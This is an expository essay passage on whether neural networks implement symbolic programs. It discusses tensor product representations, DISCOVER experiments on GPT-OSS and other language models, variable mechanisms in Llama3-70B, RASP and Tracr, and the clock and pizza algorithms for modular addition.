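One way to test whether an explanation of a network can leave out its activations is to replace them. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues computed vectors from symbols and their positions, using Smolensky's tensor product representations. They substituted these for the network's own vectors and checked whether its answers stayed correct. They hypothesize that ordinary networks learn vectors of this kind through training, without being designed to.

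### The formula and what it rules out

In a tensor product representation (TPR), each filler, or element of a structure, has a vector f, and each role, or position, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table that multiplies every number in f by every number in r. If f is (2, 1) and r is (1, 3), the table has the rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). Adding up the tables for all the filler-role pairs encodes the whole structure. McCoy and colleagues then apply a matrix W, which turns the table into a vector of the required length, and add a constant vector b:

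W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

In the simplest example, A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3. If the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC becomes (1, 3). Here W changes nothing and b is zero, so the vector's entries are the letters' numbers in order. Now suppose W turns (x, y) into (2x + y, x − y) and b is (1, 0). CA becomes (8, 2) and AC becomes (6, −2), so the entries no longer match the letters. The vectors still encode the same structure, because later layers can easily undo a linear change of this sort.

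The formula is restrictive because each pair contributes the same vector wherever it occurs. With roles that count from the left, it follows that

TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QS) + TPR(VS) = TPR(VMZ).

Subtracting QS removes the Q in first position but also subtracts an S in second position, which the original list didn't contain. Adding VS cancels the subtracted S and puts V first, while M and Z stay where they were. If the network had an arbitrary vector for each list, there would be no reason to expect this equation to hold. The formula gives the vectors for all of the roughly 321 million lists of one to six letters from b and 156 contributions, one for each of 26 letters in each of six positions.

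### Fitting the formula to a network

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. For the network that reverses lists, the researcher first chooses the roles. Gradient descent then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the formula's vector for each list as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, the researcher feeds the formula's vectors for new lists to the network's own decoder. The approximation accuracy is the share of these lists for which the decoder's entire output is correct.

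The decoder's answers play no part in the fitting, so DISCOVER avoids the danger, familiar from distributed alignment search, of building the program into the map. The researcher still supplies the roles, however. McCoy and colleagues tried five sets of them, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Right-to-left | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
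| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Neighbours (# marks an edge) | #_M | Q_Z | M_C | Z_# |
| Bag of words (no positions) | present | present | present | present |

With bidirectional roles, the approximation accuracy was at least 99.98% for all ten copies of the reversing network. Right-to-left roles did almost as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly. This makes sense because a letter's place in the reversed list depends on its distance from the end.

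McCoy and colleagues found the same result across four network designs, which they trained to copy lists, reverse them, or interleave them by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. The designs were a plain layered network, a recurrent network, a transformer, and a transformer whose decoder has access to only one of the encoder's vectors. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 settings and 0.973 in the other, the one-vector transformer on reversal.

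The formula's success does not seem to come just from having enough adjustable numbers to fit anything. The neighbour roles did worse than the bidirectional ones in every setting, even though there are 729 neighbour roles and only 21 bidirectional ones. The bag of words failed on all three tasks, but it did much better on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task that doesn't depend on the order of the input.

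Among the sorting networks, even the best roles tested reached an accuracy of only 0.871 for the ordinary transformer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the sorting networks may have only a rough version of the structure, or may have it exactly but with roles nobody tried. Both possibilities are consistent with the score.

When the roles are richer than necessary, a high score also leaves open which program the network implements. Bidirectional roles, for example, contain both the left-to-right and the right-to-left position, so they would fit even a network that used only one of these. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether networks use any TPR at all, not which one.

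### Sentences in seven language models

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector at the closing full stop would represent the whole sentence, because that is the first point where the model has processed every word. They tested seven openly released models (Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1) at five layers each. For each layer they trained a new decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone, then gave the decoder the formula's vector instead.

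For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either vector. It usually recovered more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns from the models' vectors, and about as many from the formula's. For more complex sentences, with relative clauses or passives, it usually recovered more than half from the models' vectors and did better with the formula's.

Roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar on the complex sentences, even when the decoder had to produce the sentence's grammatical tree. The full stop's vector seems to store a sentence mainly as a sequence of words.

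### GPT-OSS on six tasks

A new decoder can find structure that the language model itself does not use. In their next experiment, McCoy and colleagues therefore used GPT-OSS itself as the decoder. The six tasks were short sums, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python functions, and three grammatical transformations: active to passive, past to present, and statement to question. They replaced the model's vector with the formula's for every input token at every layer, except in wording common to all the prompts. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from these vectors.

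The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". Each token's vector had to encode the earlier tokens as well as the token itself. For example, in "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" had one role in the vector for "poet" and another in the vector for "spy". With these roles, accuracy stayed close to GPT-OSS's own on all six tasks. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

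A program written by the researchers assigned the roles, working out which noun each adjective modified before the formula produced any vector. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-OSS can use the result of such an analysis, but it does not show how the model normally carries one out.

The arithmetic result also suggests where the model can multiply. The formula adds a separate contribution for each number, and such a sum can't equal the product in general. If the contributions added up to 0 for 0 × 0, 0 × 1 and 1 × 0, they would also add up to 0 for 1 × 1. In 7 + −6 × 3, the formula's vectors can therefore encode −6, 3 and their positions, but no weighted sum of the activations gives the product for every pair of numbers. GPT-OSS still usually answered such problems correctly, so it must be able to multiply at a later stage. It might normally multiply earlier and do so later only when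 the product is missing.

### Pairs left out of the fitting

The formula would also fit a network that had unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". Such a network would have a long list of indivisible labels instead of a way of combining words with positions, like the mind Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined with two unrelated features for John. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some pairs, such as C in third position, then tested it on lists that contained them. If the network combines something common to all Cs with something common to all third positions, the formula can predict the vector for a missing pair from the other Cs and the other letters in third position, which it can't do if every pair has its own unrelated vector.

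The networks themselves had been trained on these pairs. The test is about how their vectors are organized, so it does not show that the networks would handle new combinations correctly.

McCoy and colleagues compare the results with a strong baseline. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the data used to fit the formula never had A, C or D in these positions. A formula that cannot combine fillers with roles might still place M, Q and W correctly, which leaves three letters for three gaps. There are 3! = 6 ways to fill them, so a guess is right one time in six. For n missing pairs the baseline is 1/n!, or 1 in 720 for six pairs. With one missing pair it is 100%, because only one letter and one gap remain, so only lists with several missing pairs are informative.

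When more pairs were missing, the formula scored well above this baseline for all seven language models' full stops. It also did so on average for every letter-list setting except the interleaving transformer, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. So for arithmetic, the good fit is compatible with a separate vector for each number in each position. That list would be fairly short, because the problems use 19 numbers in three positions, giving 57 number-position pairs for each type of problem.

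### Editing one pair at a time

McCoy and colleagues also edited parts of GPT-OSS's own vectors. In −2 + 3 × −4, for example, they subtracted the formula's contribution for the 3 and added its contribution for an 8, at every token and layer where the formula implied a change. This edit should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time, and edits that changed an element of a list in the Python task worked 99% of the time.

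Edits could also change a word's role. After one such edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS should respond as if the economists were polite rather than the tourists. When the task was to change the sentence's tense, moving an adjective worked in 98.0% of cases, moving a relative clause in 95.8%, and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%.

When they edited only the changed word's vectors, changes of filler worked almost as well as before, but changes of role worked much less well. A word's identity seems to be encoded mostly in its own vectors, while its place in the structure also affects the vectors of other words.

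The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 0.903. McCoy and colleagues attribute the failures to the network's approximate symbols, but they could also come from the researchers' choice of roles. To see what an edit tests, take the one that changes QMZ to QMU:

network(QMZ) − TPR(Z third) + TPR(U third) = TPR(QMU) + [network(QMZ) − TPR(QMZ)].

The edited vector is thus the formula's vector for the new list plus the part of the old list's vector that the formula missed. The replacement experiment, in which GPT-OSS lost at most 2.36 points, tested the formula's vector without this leftover. If such an edit fails where complete replacement succeeds, the leftover must be interfering.

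That still doesn't show where the leftover comes from. It may be a numerical effect that no reasonable set of symbols captures, in which case the failures are evidence about the network. Or GPT-OSS may distinguish two roles that the researchers merged, for example adjectives before a noun with a relative clause and those before a noun without one. The formula would then subtract an average of two vectors and leave part of the old structure behind, even if the network followed a richer program perfectly. Task-specific roles had already worked better than roles based on word order, so better roles might reduce the failures further.

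An edit can also appear to fail for reasons unrelated to either. When an edit changes a word's role, the word stays in its old place in the prompt, so the edited input isn't quite the same as a new sentence. GPT-OSS also gets only 76% of ordinary syllogisms right, so even a perfect edit would often appear to fail unless the tests exclude problems the model would get wrong anyway.

I therefore wouldn't treat 0.903 as a measure of how symbolic GPT-OSS is. Nearly all the edits that McCoy and colleagues describe in most detail scored 95% or more, so some of the others must have scored much lower. Finding out whether those low-scoring edits have something in common would be more informative than the average, as would checking how often the same edits fail in a network known to follow the program exactly.

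### Why the formula's vectors were easier to decode

McCoy and colleagues rely more on the complex sentences to support limitivism. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, a decoder trained only on the model's own vectors recovered 71% of these sentences exactly from those vectors and 96% from the formula's. They think the full stop's vector has an approximately symbolic structure that the decoder learns to rely on, and that the formula supplies the same structure without the noise.

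But unlike the decoder, the formula was given the sentence, so if GPT-OSS's vector has partly lost a word, the formula can put the word back. When explaining their method, McCoy and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a successful formula may contain information that the network does not.

A small example shows how this could produce the result. Suppose one activation is +1 when the object of the sentence is "doctor" and −1 when it is "lawyer", but in 30% of sentences the other words push it to 0. A decoder that reads the sign, and guesses when the activation is 0, will be right 85% of the time. The formula can't represent the effect of the other words, because each pair contributes the same amount in every sentence. Its best fit is +0.7 for "doctor" and −0.7 for "lawyer", and with those values the decoder is right every time. In the 30% of sentences where the activation was 0, the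 information about the object came from the sentence, not from the network.

"Noise" is also a slightly misleading word, because in ordinary use GPT-OSS computes the full stop's vector from the text by a fixed procedure. A sufficiently flexible formula could therefore reproduce the vector exactly from the sentence, including whatever makes it hard to decode. The TPR is easier to decode because it is too simple to reproduce these complications.

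The result still supports McCoy and colleagues' view. The decoder had never received the formula's vectors, and it would probably not have handled them so well unless it had learnt to decode something very like a TPR. The example with "doctor" and "lawyer" also has such a structure, though an imperfect one. It is unclear whether the network's vector lacks the information or contains it in a form that this decoder could not use. A more powerful decoder could help to settle this by recovering 96% of the sentences from the original vectors, which would show that they contained the information. If every decoder stopped near 71%, the formula was probably restoring information that the vectors lacked.

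I find it at least as plausible that the formula treats useful information as noise and removes it. GPT-OSS uses the vector at the full stop to predict what comes next, and it doesn't need to store the sentence there word for word, because later tokens can draw on the words directly. Information about the topic or about who is likely to be mentioned next could be useful to the model while making the words harder to decode.

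The right test would be to put the cleaner vectors back into the language model and see whether it performs better. The six tasks offer a rough version of this test. On syllogisms, GPT-OSS's accuracy could have risen by 24 points, but replacing its vectors changed it by no more than 2.36 points. If the model's mistakes came mainly from representing symbols imprecisely, cleaner vectors should have helped more. This is only weak evidence, because the mistakes may instead arise in later reasoning that the replacement didn't alter.

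On any of these interpretations, we would have evidence of a limit only if the gap between 0.71 and 0.96 shrank as models grew or trained for longer.

### Templates, chosen roles and missing process

All these experiments used inputs generated from templates. The complex sentences, for example, used 80 nouns, 16 main verbs and a small grammar that never nested one relative clause inside another. McCoy and colleagues point out that a simple symbolic program could do every task they studied perfectly. They did not test ordinary prose, where a word's meaning often depends on the words around it and the case that networks use something beyond symbols is strongest.

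McCoy and colleagues also chose the roles by hand. An earlier version of the method learnt the roles itself, but they avoided it because they wanted to study how networks encode features separately from which features they encode. Even with the right roles, a good fit would not identify the network's exact encoding scheme, because all the main proposals for encoding symbolic structure in vectors are special cases of the researchers' formula.

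Finally, the formula describes finished vectors, not how a network builds them. Most networks have no operation that computes a tensor product. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. Leaving out the building process is a serious gap for the question of implementation, because a program consists of steps as well as states.

### Variables at work in Llama 3

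In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third, such as "cup ink cup", "log sea log", "pin hat". This pattern is ABA, so the answer is "pin", whereas an ABB pattern would make it "hat". The words were random, so associations between them could not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

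Yang and colleagues argue that the model solves the task in three stages. Each stage uses a different set of attention heads (every layer has several, which work in parallel):

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the last word of each example with the words before it. In "cup ink cup" they find a match in first position and pass on the position rather than the word. The result works like the variable A.
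2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the variables from the earlier examples to predict that the next item will again be A.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the word that A stands for in the incomplete example and output "pin".

A programmer would recognize the last step as dereferencing, which means using a variable to look up its value.

To separate variables from words, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "cup ink cup" and "ink cup cup". Both end in "cup", but "cup" is A in the first and B in the second. They took a head's output at the last word of the ABB examples and inserted it into the run with ABA examples. This should change nothing if the head carried only the word "cup", but if it carried the variable, the model should shift from "pin", the ABA answer, towards "hat", the ABB answer. Heads in early layers had this effect at the ends of the examples,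 and heads in middle layers had it at the end of the whole prompt. The researchers identified the retrieval heads with a similar swap that kept the pattern but exchanged "pin" and "hat".

Other tests also supported the account. The heads attended to the positions it predicts, and their outputs were similar when the variable (or, for retrieval heads, the word) was the same. When Yang and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to almost zero. When they instead disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of them to do comparable damage.

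They conclude that the three kinds of head are both necessary and sufficient for the task. The claim that they are necessary is well supported, but the claim that they are sufficient goes further than the evidence. The main score measures how far a swap moves the model's preference, not whether its answer changes. If the model prefers "pin" to "hat" by 4 points before the swap and by 1 point after it, the swap scores 3 even though the answer is still "pin". The rest of the network also kept running throughout, so the swaps didn't test whether the three kinds of head are enough on their own.

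Yang and colleagues say that the model probably carries out these steps only approximately. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads contained some information about the particular words, so the variables were not completely abstract. The researchers suggest that this might explain why a language model's reasoning can depend on a problem's content as well as its form.

This account describes the kind of process that DISCOVER leaves out, and retrieving a word by its variable resembles recovering a filler from its role. But the two studies examined different models on different tasks, so their findings don't automatically add up to one account of how a language model handles a sentence.

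### Do other networks use the same steps?

The closest thing to a reply to Yang and colleagues is *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), which shares an author with their paper. Li and Webb trained small transformers from scratch on the same two patterns, with one example per prompt. The networks developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. They stored the two words of the incomplete example in separate sets of coordinates, and later layers rotated these, depending on the pattern, so that the right word ended up where the output layer would read it. Two networks can therefore share the first step of a program but complete the task differently.

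Li and Webb also found networks that generalized without an abstract variable of this kind. To test for one, they averaged the vectors at the end of many ABA examples, did the same for many ABB examples, exchanged one average for the other in a new prompt, and counted how often the answer switched. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two patterns, the networks answered new prompts correctly, but only 5% of answers switched. With ten patterns, 95% switched, and with at least 500 words and two patterns, nearly all switched. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the variable if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

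A low switching rate shows that success on new prompts is poor evidence for a variable that works the same way for every word. It does not prove that the network lacks symbols, since the network might encode the pattern differently for different words. Attention is apparently not required for symbols, because every run of a plain layered network without it reached a switching rate of 100%. Griffiths and colleagues had likened the attention of transformers to the memory addressing of symbolic computers, and attention may still make symbols easier to learn.

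*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports a related mechanism in a model with only two layers. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced all three stages in three families of language models and found them active well before the models became accurate. The causal contribution of individual heads increased as much as eightfold between one example and ten. When Wessel transferred activations between runs with different numbers of examples, accuracy with a single example rose from 17% to 88%.

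The three-stage program is the same whether the model is given one example or ten, and it has no variable for how strongly each stage operates. It can explain what the model does when it succeeds, but explaining why the model so often fails after one example seems to require knowing how strong the activations are.

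## Small networks whose algorithm has been worked out

Llama3-70B has thousands of attention heads, and researchers who identify a few of them have to leave the rest running. Researchers can inspect small networks far more completely. They even know the program in some small networks in advance, because they wrote it themselves and translated it into weights.

### From a written program to weights

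*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable is a sequence with one value for each position in the text. Elementwise operations change each value separately and correspond to the plain layers of neurons between a transformer's attention layers. The operations "select" and "aggregate" together correspond to attention. "Select" chooses which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions. If the third position selects the first two, which hold 10 and 20, it gets 15.

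Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example calculates, at every position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

1. The variable is_x is 1 where the letter is "x" and 0 elsewhere.
2. Each position selects itself and all earlier positions.
3. The fraction is the average of is_x over the selected positions.

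For "x a c x", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1, and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The compiler reserves a separate place in the activation vector for each variable. In this example the vector at each position has 14 numbers, 12 for the input and one each for is_x and the fraction. A layer of neurons reads the number that marks the letter "x" and writes 1 or 0 in the place for is_x. The attention layer then gives every position up to the current one the same score, so softmax gives them equal weights. At the fourth letter each weight is 1/4, and the result is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The compiler works out every weight from the program, so the network isn't trained.

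The compiled transformer implements the program by construction, because the compiler fixes which activation stands for which variable before the network receives any input. Nobody has to search for a map, so the triviality problem doesn't arise. The program also predicts the effects of interventions. If a researcher changes is_x at the third letter from 0 to 1, the fraction at the fourth letter becomes 3/4. Anyone who has the program can ignore the weights, so the compiled transformer is a mere implementation.

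Even a compiled network doesn't always match its program exactly. The compiler approximates functions of continuous numbers, such as squaring, with joined straight-line segments, so the result can be slightly wrong between the joins. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress the variables in some compiled networks into shorter vectors. This removed unneeded variables and made the less important ones overlap, so the variables no longer had separate places.

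*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles a different language from RASP, inspired by production systems, which are sets of condition-action rules that psychologists have used to model thinking. So a transformer can run a symbolic program, but early evidence was mixed on whether training leads to one. *Thinking Like Transformers* found that RASP programs helped predict how many layers and heads a trained transformer needs for a task. But *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) points out that when the task was to reverse a sequence, the trained network's attention only partly matched the pattern in the RASP program.

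### From trained weights to a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the ordinary way on tasks such as sorting, copying and finding the most frequent character, then converted the weights into a dialect of RASP. The conversion is exact if the step that rescales each layer's activations behaves like a linear function.

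Converting a network exactly into a program does not necessarily explain how it works. A four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which is no easier to understand than the weights. Huang and colleagues then removed the parts that made little difference to the output and, where they could, replaced learnt tables with simple standard ones. This left three lines, which calculate each character's share of the string and favour the largest. Simplifying the 56-line program from a one-layer network trained on the same task produced an equivalent of these three lines.

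A conversion counted as successful if the short program and the network agreed on at least 90% of inputs. Conversion succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network trained on short inputs could also handle longer ones, and failed for the three on which no network could. The researchers also trained networks to recognize which symbols may come next in simple artificial languages. The method recovered programs for 9 of the 14 languages on which the networks could handle longer inputs, and for none of the other three. In the five failures among those 14, the network may contain no short program, or the method may have missed it.

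The algorithm a network learns can differ from the one a programmer would write. The handwritten sorting program in *Tracr* finds each number's place in the sorted list by counting how many numbers are smaller. The trained transformer writes the sorted list one number at a time, so at each step it looks for the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. Both procedures are symbolic, but someone who tested the network only for the first would have missed the one it uses.

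### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. The obvious symbolic program adds the two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorized those pairs, but after around 10,000 passes through them it also answered nearly all the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

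Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network adds angles. It turns each number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the pairs for a and b:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

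which is highest when c is the right answer.

On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, so its pair is (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, so its pair is (0, 1). The formulas give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the point at 30°. The candidate answer 1 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, directly opposite, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's 1. The network avoids this problem by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. Some other wrong answers score higher than −2, but none reaches 5.

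### How much the formula explained

Both the weights and interventions support this account. The weights from the neurons to the output consist almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% left over. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores badly hurt performance, while deleting other frequencies did no harm.

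A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the network's average error fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005. The drop in error is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sum contains a + b − c and so solves the problem by itself. Any formula that scored the right answer far enough above the others would have lowered the error.

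Another of their tests avoids this problem. They kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and five sines. The error halved, even though they had not supplied the sum. When they discarded those ten directions and kept the rest, the error rose to 5.27, worse than guessing. The unexplained part of the activations apparently contributed nothing useful.

The training run also gives limitivists measurements they usually lack, of a network approaching a particular algorithm. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would do with only the five frequencies. Its performance on this measure improved gradually for thousands of passes while the full network still failed on new pairs, and the memorized answers faded later. However, the algorithm it approached consists of waves and is nothing like the textbook rule.

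### Clocks and pizzas

The method of adding angles, now called the clock, requires multiplying a value for a by a value for b. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention held constant. The networks with constant attention also learnt the task, but by a different procedure.

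The pizza, as Zhong and colleagues call it, averages the two points on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the average of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge. The average of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies in exactly the opposite direction, 0.97 of the way out. Both are on one line through the centre, as is the average of every other pair that adds up to 1. The network only has to work out which line the average is on, and for this it needs absolute values rather than multiplication. Its score for c is

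|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

so the right answer scores less if the two numbers are far apart on the circle:

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is its centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the network cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

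To see the difference in real networks, Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of the circles, each corresponding to a frequency. The pizza formula then explained over 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. This network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the ordinary network needed only three to get every sum right. The pizza network's errors fell on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle. In the complete network, the other circles compensate for these errors, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

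### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later cast doubt on this division in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that clocks, pizzas and plain layered networks all carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

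Each frequency in a network gives high scores to a group of candidate answers, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fit this prediction well. They compare the clock and pizza algorithms to two pieces of code that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

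Whether there are two algorithms or one therefore depends on how detailed the description is. But the abstract algorithm requires only enough frequencies whose neurons pick out groups that contain the answer. It does not specify how a particular network combines a and b.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, including a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. They looked at the values that reach the neurons, before the non-linear function is applied, and found that the clock network had the same disc of averages for each frequency as the pizza network. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, form a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and the disc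 is a flattened version of it.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) seems to contradict this, but the two results may be compatible. The paper uses a measure from Zhong and colleagues that is near 1 if the right answer's score does not depend on the distance between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues' clock network had a value of 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* all had values between 0.976 and 0.990, which would make them clocks. However, each of their neurons has separate incoming weights for the two numbers, as in the networks that form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the right answer's score hardly depends on the distance in those networks either, so a high value may indicate a torus instead of a clock.

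Researchers have also begun to study why training produces waves. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron, and the random starting weights determine which one dominates. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such analyses assume waves, and that earlier work has not fully explained why training produces them.

### Is an algorithm made of waves symbolic?

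The rule "add, then take the remainder" computes 10 + 3 by first producing 13 and then subtracting 12. The clock has no separate state for 13. On a circle, 13 and 1 are the same angle, so the clock reaches the same state for 10 + 3 as for 0 + 1. The pizza also retains how far apart the two numbers were, but not whether their sum passed 12. The rule therefore describes the task but not the mechanism. One could shorten the rule to a single step with no intermediate sum, but then any network that gives the right answers would satisfy it.

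*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learnt to do modular multiplication with a version of the clock algorithm. With a modulus of 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1. If a network arranges the numbers by exponent, it can multiply them by adding angles. Much the same mechanism can therefore serve for both addition and multiplication, even though their textbook rules differ.

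A program that composes rotations is a better symbolic candidate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the network as representing numbers by rotations and composing them. The 12-hour clock has only twelve rotations, so a program could have a symbol for each and a table for combining them. An ideal clock would go through the states of that program. But the table doesn't explain why a network with 113 numbers uses several frequencies or why a single pizza circle fails on 1 + 7, both of which follow from the cosines.

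The clock and pizza algorithms can each be written in a few lines of code, but their variables are continuous quantities. If a symbolic program has to work on discrete symbols that stand for things in the task, these algorithms aren't symbolic programs. A slide rule is similar. It multiplies by adding lengths, and although its scales carry numerals, the lengths explain why it works and why a reading can be slightly off. We wouldn't call it a symbol manipulator just because its procedure fits on a page.

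Computers round every number, so arguably nothing in a real network is truly continuous. Huang and colleagues prove that their dialect of RASP, with rounding and some further restrictions, computes exactly the same functions as a language whose variables are all counts or truth values. This doesn't imply that the discrete version of a particular network would be short or easy to understand, because the theorem is only about which functions the two languages can express.

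An example from McCracken and colleagues shows that the boundary between discrete and continuous can also be a matter of degree. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers. It has the value 1 at 0, 6 and 12, so a neuron that uses it responds to a genuine symbol, the remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, the values at 0, 6 and 12 are 1, 0.996 and 0.982, so the neuron treats these numbers as almost the same and the symbolic description is only approximate. This is a small example of limitivism, though the task changes rather than the size or training of the network.

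### Following a chain of variables

Symbols play a clearer role in variable binding, which computer scientists regard as central to symbolic computation. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q". Each program had 16 such lines and ended with a query for the value of one variable. Finding the value of z requires tracing it to q, then to b, then to 8. Chains had up to four steps, and other chains in the same program served as distractions.

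Training went through three phases. For the first 800 steps the network learnt only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network began answering with a number from the first or second line of the program. This often works, since long chains tend to start near the top. In the last phase accuracy rose above 99.9%. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

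Wu and colleagues traced the mechanism with interchange interventions, inserting activations from a copy of the program that had a different number at the start of the chain. In the middle layers, the value moved from the end of one line in the chain to the end of the next. Heads in the last layers then moved it to the position where the network gives its answer. One head took part in both the second and third steps, much as a loop reuses the same lines of code.

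They also found separate directions in the activations for values and names, ten for the digits and 26 for the letters. Swapping only the digit directions had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the letter directions did in 87.08%. This comes close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, because the variable and its value are distinct parts of the representation and the later computation depends on both. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) also reports that a transformer's activations for each variable form a cluster, regardless of the surrounding code.

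The network doesn't keep a table of all the variables and update it after every line, as an ordinary computer would. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read such a table from the activations at the end of a line, and even the best recovered only 31% of the assigned values. They infer that the network tracks only the information it needs. The question that determines which chain matters comes last, and information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the network can't ignore the distracting chains from the start. More probably, it resolves each line at that line's own position, so that no single vector holds the whole table.

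The account is also less complete for long chains. In four-step programs the inserted values lost their effect after the second step, although the network still answered correctly. It even did well on chains of up to 13 steps if the number was not on the first two lines. A 12-layer network can't follow 13 links at one per layer, so it must sometimes resolve several links at once, or use a route that the interventions missed.

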